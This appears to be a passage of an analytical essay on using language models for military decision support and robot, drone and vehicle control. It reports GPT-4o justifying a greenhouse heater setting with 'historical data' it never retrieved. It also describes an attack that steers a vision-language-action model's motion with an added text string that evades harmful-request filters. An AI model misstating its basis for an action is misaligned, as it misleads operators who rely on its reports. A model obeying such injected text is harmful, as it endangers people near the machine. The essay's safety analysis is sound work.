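Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the distinction between advising and controlling is superficial for weapons. She argues that if Anthropic considers its models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, they must also be too unreliable for decision support. The two uses differ only in that decision support keeps a person between the model and the weapon, and automation bias is likely to affect that person. She also writes that such models are often only about 50% accurate. Accuracy varies widely by task, but her argument doesn't depend on that figure.

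It depends on how many errors the person catches:

wrong actions = wrong recommendations × share that the person misses

If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who catches 10% of the errors lets 45 become wrong actions, while one who catches 90% lets only five through. The experiments suggest that both catch rates are realistic.

An autonomous weapon's error takes effect at once, whereas an adviser's error takes effect only if someone acts on the advice, and that person may have the time, information and authority to stop it. This is the best reply to Khlaaf. It works well when an engineer can inspect the motor before acting on a fault diagnosis, but not when a commander has a minute to approve a target and can see only what the same system displays.

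Some experts on military AI share part of Khlaaf's concern. Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the cadet study, oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The introduction to his interview in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes the real risk as less about killer drones than about "generals over-trusting their dashboards". Khlaaf is right that putting a person between the model and the action doesn't make the model's advice safe, and her conclusion goes too far only where that person can catch the errors.

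### When advice is not critical

Advice is non-critical if the person can check it against an independent source in the time available and no safety function depends on the answer.

An independent source is one that the model's error can't also affect, such as a raw sensor log rather than a second summary by the same model. Time also matters, because haste can make mistakes worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in samples, and wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the errors larger.

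An engineer can check whether a safety function depends on the model by considering what would happen if the model produced no output. For example, if a pilot stops watching the battery because the model usually generates a warning when the charge is low, a missing warning can bring down the drone. Requiring the pilot to approve every recommendation doesn't prevent this, because the pilot receives no recommendation to review.

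The same job can therefore be harmless in one organisation and critical in another:

| Job | What a person can check it against | When it becomes critical |
|---|---|---|
| Flight summary | The full log | Technicians use it alone to decide on repairs |
| Fault diagnosis | Telemetry and the aircraft itself | It clears a damaged drone to fly |
| Alert in flight | Other instruments, if there is time | The pilot stops watching them, or the alert blocks commands |
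| Autopilot settings | A simulator | A program uploads them without review |
| Test cases | The code and the test logs | They replace other tests |
| Safety rule | An expert's reading of the formula | A monitor enforces it unconfirmed |

The Collins cruise-altitude adviser meets the conditions fairly well, since an older algorithm can provide the answer independently.

### Screening advice before an operator sees it

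Software can reject some bad advice before anyone acts on it. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for evaluating LLM advice in chemical plants. The model must submit a structured record of its diagnosis, evidence and proposed action. Fixed rules then test the action separately from the diagnosis.

The same approach could work for drones. Suppose vibration is rising on an inspection drone, and a model correctly diagnoses a damaged propeller and recommends flying 1.5 kilometres home.

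| ADMITBench gate | Question | Result for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Is the record complete and valid? | Pass |
| T1 | Is the evidence current and consistent? | Pass, the readings are two seconds old |
| T2 | Does the record address the hazard? | Pass, it recognises that the propeller may break |
| T3 | Do the model's authority and the procedures allow the action? | Fail, the procedure requires landing at the nearest marked site |
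| T4 | Are the physical consequences acceptable? | Fail, the route home crosses a busy road |

An action that fails any of these gates gets no score, however convincing its explanation is. Actions that pass can then be ranked by usefulness. "Verify", "hold" and "escalate" are also valid answers, so a model doesn't have to recommend an intervention when the sensors disagree.

The rules also depend on the model's level of authority. At the lowest level, it may explain and recommend checks but may not issue instructions for direct execution. At the middle level, it may propose limited corrections for a person to approve. At the highest, it may propose actions within a fixed operating range. A model can't raise its own level by describing the situation as urgent.

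ADMITBench evaluates advice offline and is not a live filter. A drone company would have to write its own rules and make sure the check on consequences finished in time. The first release covers one reactor and one distillation column, both modelled by the same team, and Misra and colleagues report no results for any language model. They also leave open how operators would respond. Operators might examine advice less carefully if they knew it had passed a screen.

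### A thousand targets in a day

In late February 2026, two days after Amodei's statement on autonomous weapons, the United States began air strikes on Iran. According to the EurAsian Times, the US military used Claude with Maven, a system that combines data to identify targets, for real-time targeting and to prioritize targets. The military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a decision, because many people work in parallel and planners may have chosen some of the targets before the war. But Kahn and colleagues cite reports that Maven cut the time needed to get information to senior commanders from hours or days to minutes. Claude's role was advisory, but a strike could depend on its answer, and nobody could undo a strike. These accounts don't trace any particular strike to an error by Claude.

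## Robots and vehicles in which learned models do issue motion commands

Some engineers let a learned model control a machine's motion, not just advise on it. Driverless taxis carry passengers this way, and a neural network has beaten champion pilots in drone races. A rule against all learned models in control loops would ban both, even though the racing network contains no language model.

### GPT-4o runs a greenhouse

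In *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) used GPT-4o, a general-purpose LLM, as the controller for a small greenhouse. The greenhouse is a box about half a metre wide with a plant, a 100-watt heater and a fan. A sensor records the temperature every 60 seconds. A program sends GPT-4o the current, outside and target temperatures, and GPT-4o returns a heater setting and turns the fan on or off.

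Rasheed and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a model predictive controller and with a network trained by reinforcement learning. The predictive controller had the smallest average error. GPT-4o's results varied widely with the tools it had, but its best version followed the target temperature about as well as the predictive controller, while using the heater and fan more. The researchers don't say which controller is best because the sensor can be off by half a degree.

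GPT-4o needed no training for the job, and an operator could change its priorities with one sentence. For instance, telling it to use the fan less reduced fan use, though some versions then followed the target less closely.

The logs in the team's second paper, *Large Language Models for Control* (2025), are less reassuring. In one case, GPT-4o had to warm the box from 28.4 to 31 degrees using records of an earlier experiment. It set the heater to 75% and turned on the fan, which blows in air at 22.6 degrees. It cited "historical data" as the reason, though it had never retrieved the temperature records.

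In another case, the target was 30 degrees. A tool predicted 30.08 degrees at full heat and 28.93 at 80% heat. GPT-4o chose 80%, which is described in the log as the setting that came closest to 30. The paper presents this case as a good use of the tool. For the first case, it recommends a rule that blocks any action until the model has retrieved some data.

Neither mistake mattered much, because the air warms slowly and another reading follows a minute later. A quadcopter's attitude loop, at 400 updates a second, runs 24,000 times faster. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one would probably make fewer such mistakes. The experiment shows that an LLM can close a control loop when the process is slow and errors do little harm.

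### Flying in short steps

Park and colleagues compensated for a slow model by having the drone fly in short steps. The model selects one of four actions: fly toward a point in the camera image, turn, hold position while the model reasons, or signal arrival. A rule-based controller carries out the action. In the outdoor simulations, each step covers at most 3 metres at up to 1.2 metres per second, and the controller shortens the steps near the target.

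They also trained a small model for this job, using drone actions they derived from public images with depth data. Its success rate in simulation rose from 0% to 31.2%. On a real drone, it succeeded in 11 of 20 flights, two more than Gemini 3.7 Flash. That difference is too small to rank the models, but the gap was larger when the target moved. The small model, which answers in 0.6 seconds, succeeded in 5 of those 10 flights, Claude Opus 5 in 2 and Gemini in none.

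The training made the same small model worse at giving orders to four other drone-flying models, a task where its successes fell from 10 of 30 to 1 of 30. A language model trained to fly can lose the general ability that made it attractive.

### Letting a model set the gains

An LLM can also have a less direct role, adjusting a conventional controller that runs the fast loop. *AgenticControl* (2025) describes LLMs that tuned a controller for a double inverted pendulum, two rods joined end to end that must be balanced upright. Each model proposed gains and revised them based on how well they worked. DeepSeek's models needed about 50 rounds and GPT-4o mini about 120, while Gemma 2 never met the targets.

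The models' best gains settled the pendulum faster and with less effort than gains from a standard formula, the linear-quadratic regulator. The comparison slightly favors the models, because an engineer chooses how the formula weighs error against effort, and a different choice would have changed the gains.

A hundred bad guesses cost nothing in a simulator, but a drone in flight may not survive one. Gains do have an advantage over most of what an LLM produces, which is that ordinary software can often calculate their effect in advance. Take a simplified height controller that corrects the drone's climb rate every *T* seconds with gain *K*. After each cycle,

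next error = (1 − *K* · *T*) · error

If *T* is 0.1 seconds, a gain of 5 halves the error every cycle. A gain of 25 multiplies it by −1.5, so the drone overshoots by more each time. A program can therefore reject any gain of 20 or more without knowing how the model produced it. Real autopilots have many interacting gains, so the calculation needs matrices and a good mathematical model of the aircraft.

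Du and Chan treat an LLM in this role as an unreliable network link. A slow answer counts as a delay, a failed call as a lost message and a wrong answer as a disturbance. Control engineers already have mathematical methods for all three, but few published systems come with a proof of stability, which Du and Chan call the field's central open problem. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, likewise describe LLMs as aids to control engineers, not replacements.

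### From images to motion

Engineers usually build a vision-language-action model (VLA) by taking a model trained on text and images and training it further on recordings of robots. The VLA receives camera images, an instruction and the robot's joint positions, and outputs numbers that describe a motion. For one arm, these might be three numbers for the hand's change in position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper.

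In the simplest form of training, people steer the robot through a task many times. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to reduce

error = sum of (predicted motion − demonstrated motion)²

Early VLAs such as OpenVLA produced each number as a token, one after another, which made them slow in the same way as an LLM. *UAV-Flow++* (2026) explains that a later version, OpenVLA-OFT, outputs a whole batch of motions in parallel. This is faster and also removes a source of unpredictable delay, because the model can't produce a longer answer.

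The first VLA in Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics series, described in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), splits the work between a large model in the cloud and a small decoder on the robot. The system takes about a quarter of a second to turn an image into a batch of motions and supplies 50 motions a second. Physical Intelligence, the company behind the π0.5 model that Grant and colleagues tested, reached the same rate with its first model, π0. A quarter-second reaction time is fast enough for many tabletop tasks but would be about six times too slow for the attitude loop in the earlier delay calculation.

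### A slow model above a fast one

*Helix*, from the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes the problem behind most current designs. Models that understand images and language are general but slow, and networks that control motion are fast but not general, so Figure uses one of each.

According to Curiosity's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)*, the original Helix uses a model with about 7 billion parameters to interpret the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. This model outputs a list of numbers rather than words, which a network with 80 million parameters combines with fresh sensor readings to control the upper body 200 times a second. The smaller network can therefore correct a grip about 25 times before the larger model updates the goal. Nvidia's GR00T N1 has a similar split, with its two parts running about 10 and 120 times a second.

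Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a third network, added below these two. It has 10 million parameters and sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second to keep the robot balanced. Figure trained it in simulation on more than 1,000 hours of human movement, and it replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code.

This design is the boldest of the group because a learned network now keeps the humanoid from falling over, a job much like a quadcopter's attitude control. But that network receives only data on joint positions and the body's motion, not images or language, and the language model is two layers above it.

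Figure demonstrated Helix 02 with a four-minute video in which a robot empties and reloads a dishwasher in 61 actions without human help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that the company gave no error rate and didn't say how many attempts the video took. The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each action succeeded 95% of the time and the robot could never recover from a mistake, the chance of completing all 61 would be

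0.95⁶¹ ≈ 0.04

or about one attempt in 23. The robot can recover from some mistakes, so its true odds were probably better, but one video can't establish them.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces a VLA that can control an entire humanoid, while a separate reasoning model plans tasks lasting several minutes. Google DeepMind's published success rates for the VLA are 45.7% to 76.3% on whole-body tasks and 32% to 92% on tasks with a many-fingered hand, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

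A smaller version runs on the robot, which removes the network delay and keeps camera images off the cloud. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports that with more training data, the model's success rate rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on one robot that was new to it and from 24.4% to 75.6% on another.

Models also do worse on motions they weren't trained on. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports that the older VLA had an average progress score of 0.83 on familiar tasks and 0.54 on tasks that required new actions. That level of performance would be unacceptable for keeping an aircraft in the air, but it can be good enough for tidying a room, where a robot can often recover from a failed attempt by picking the object up again.

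### The layers beneath the model

Google DeepMind recommends using its on-device VLA with a reasoning model above it to judge whether a task is safe, and conventional controllers below it to avoid collisions, keep balance and limit force. It also recommends safety mechanisms specific to the robot's hardware. The company has mainly evaluated this VLA on stationary two-armed robots, and it excludes mobile robots from the safety assessment.

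The reasoning model can stop a robot when a person comes too close. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this feature, in an earlier version of the model, is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A light curtain or a force limit in the motor controller still has to provide that guarantee.

Researchers have also used barrier functions to filter the motion commands of VLAs. VLSA, a system that Taheri and colleagues describe, represents the robot's hand and each obstacle as an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. If the VLA's next motion would cause a collision, the filter changes it just enough to prevent that. The filter checks only the current motion, not the whole task.

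Force limits work well because they make many mistakes harmless. A 5-kilogram arm moving at 0.25 metres per second carries about 0.16 joules of energy, enough for a gentle bump. The 15-kilogram inspection drone from the certification example would hit the ground with about 7,400 joules if it fell from 50 metres.

A slow arm is still dangerous if it is holding a blade. *LEASH* (2026) describes tests in which four general models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, commanded a real robot arm. They had to move a cleaver around a person's hand and pass someone a small knife. None completed either task safely. In many trials, the arm never began the required movement, which was safe but left the task undone. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had rarely declined tasks involving people, so the simulated tests were a poor guide to how they behaved with a real person.

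### Neural networks that fly

Several groups have connected VLAs to drones. CognitiveDrone did so in simulation and RaceVLA on real aircraft, and both output velocity commands. *Exp2VLA* (2026) reports that RaceVLA's model is too large to run on the drone, so it runs on a stationary computer and sends its commands over a network. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026) describes GRaD-Nav++, a lighter model designed to run entirely on board. The flight controller still keeps the drone level when it receives velocity commands, so VLAs that output velocities have about as much authority as an LLM that sends them through MAVLink, though the VLAs can issue commands more often.

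The networks that replace more of the autopilot are much smaller and don't process language. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reviews them. One computes motor commands in 7 microseconds, more than 400,000 times faster than a three-second answer from an LLM. Another, running 100 times a second using data from the drone's own camera and motion sensors, beat world-champion pilots in races.

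Even racing drones often keep a conventional low-level control loop. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), the network outputs target thrust and rotation rates 50 times a second, and a conventional controller running 500 times a second adjusts the drone to match the target rotation rates.

A learned controller is most useful when the aircraft changes during flight. *Adaptive Aerial Loco-Manipulation Policy Learning via LLM-Assisted Proactive Task Generation* (2026) describes a drone with a robot arm. Extending the arm moves the drone's centre of mass, and a controller with fixed gains has trouble compensating. While the arm moved, the learned controller, a neural network, held the drone's position with an average error of 3.17 centimetres, compared with 15.55 centimetres for a conventional controller. A language model helped create the training tasks but was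 not used during flight. The network's weights stayed fixed, and each calculation took about 1.7 milliseconds of the 10 available.

The advantage disappears in an ordinary hover. In *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026), the conventional controller held a small drone's position more accurately than the neural network did, even with its standard settings, although the network's motor commands were slightly smoother.

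### Driverless taxis

The best evidence that a learned system can be trusted comes from driverless cars. Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, based on more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026). The analysis is the company's own, but it uses data from ordinary traffic rather than a benchmark.

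In December 2025, Waymo described a driving system in which a fast network combines camera, radar and laser data, and a slower vision-language model interprets unusual scenes. A third component uses the output of both to plan the car's path, and a separate layer checks that path.

The distance is long enough to measure injuries but not deaths. American traffic causes roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would cause about three in 270 million miles, too few for a reliable comparison. At an average speed of 20 miles per hour, that distance takes 13.5 million hours, and demonstrating aviation's strictest failure rate would take more than 200 times as long. The record also combines many versions of the software.

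A good record in one setting doesn't guarantee good performance in another. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its city service running, at more than half a million rides a week.

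The pause shows that a limited setting helps, because an operator can withdraw cars from the roads they handle badly without stopping the whole service. But the incidents also show that a rare situation can remain untested after millions of miles. A construction closure is hard to describe with a fixed rule, and a collision monitor might not flag a car driving into a closed lane that is empty.

### What carries over to language models

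These systems differ in how much language they involve and in what controls the fast movements:

| System | Language model's part | What issues the motion commands | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse | Chooses every setting | GPT-4o | About once a minute |
| Park and colleagues' drone | Chooses every step | A general or specially trained model, through a rule-based controller | Every 0.6 to 3.5 seconds |
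| Helix 02 | Interprets the scene and sets goals | Two smaller networks | 200 and 1,000 times a second |
| Racing drone with a 50-per-second network | None | A small network, above a conventional controller | 50 times a second |
| Drone with an arm | None in flight | A small network | 100 times a second |
| Waymo's cars | Helps interpret unusual scenes | A learned planner whose path a separate layer checks | Not published |

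The systems in the table are evidence against a blanket ban on learned models, but they give little support for putting a chatbot in a fast control loop. The fast networks respond within a predictable time. Their developers train them for the task and can freeze the version they tested. A hosted LLM has no bound on its response time and usually has not been trained on the vehicle it commands.

The objection that existing technology is enough is also weaker for VLAs, because conventional programming has never produced a robot that can tidy any room on request. A VLA that succeeds 60% of the time may therefore be the best option available. The same argument doesn't apply to height control, where a few lines of arithmetic already work.

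Li and colleagues reviewed model-written programs for the physical world and found that programs tend to do better than VLAs when the structure of a task changes. An LLM can write such a program in advance, so an engineer can read it before the robot moves.

Opacity remains a problem even when a model is fast and well trained. The π0.5 model repeated an old movement in a new scene, even though it was designed for robots and was doing the kind of task it was built for. Waymo's record is statistical evidence that its cars are safer on the roads where they drive, but it doesn't let anyone predict what the network will do at the next unusual road closure.

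VLAs can also be attacked through their text instructions. Taheri and colleagues cite a study in which researchers steered a VLA's output toward a motion of their choice by adding a string of text to its instruction. The text didn't have to mention anything harmful, so a filter that looks for dangerous requests could miss it. A small flight network that reads only motion sensors has no text input to attack, though false sensor readings can still make it issue wrong commands.

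Drones lack two advantages that helped the other machines. They can't simply stop when something goes wrong, as a robot arm or a taxi on a city street usually can. Waymo also collected its miles with its own closely managed fleet, and no drone operator has published a comparable record for a language model in command.
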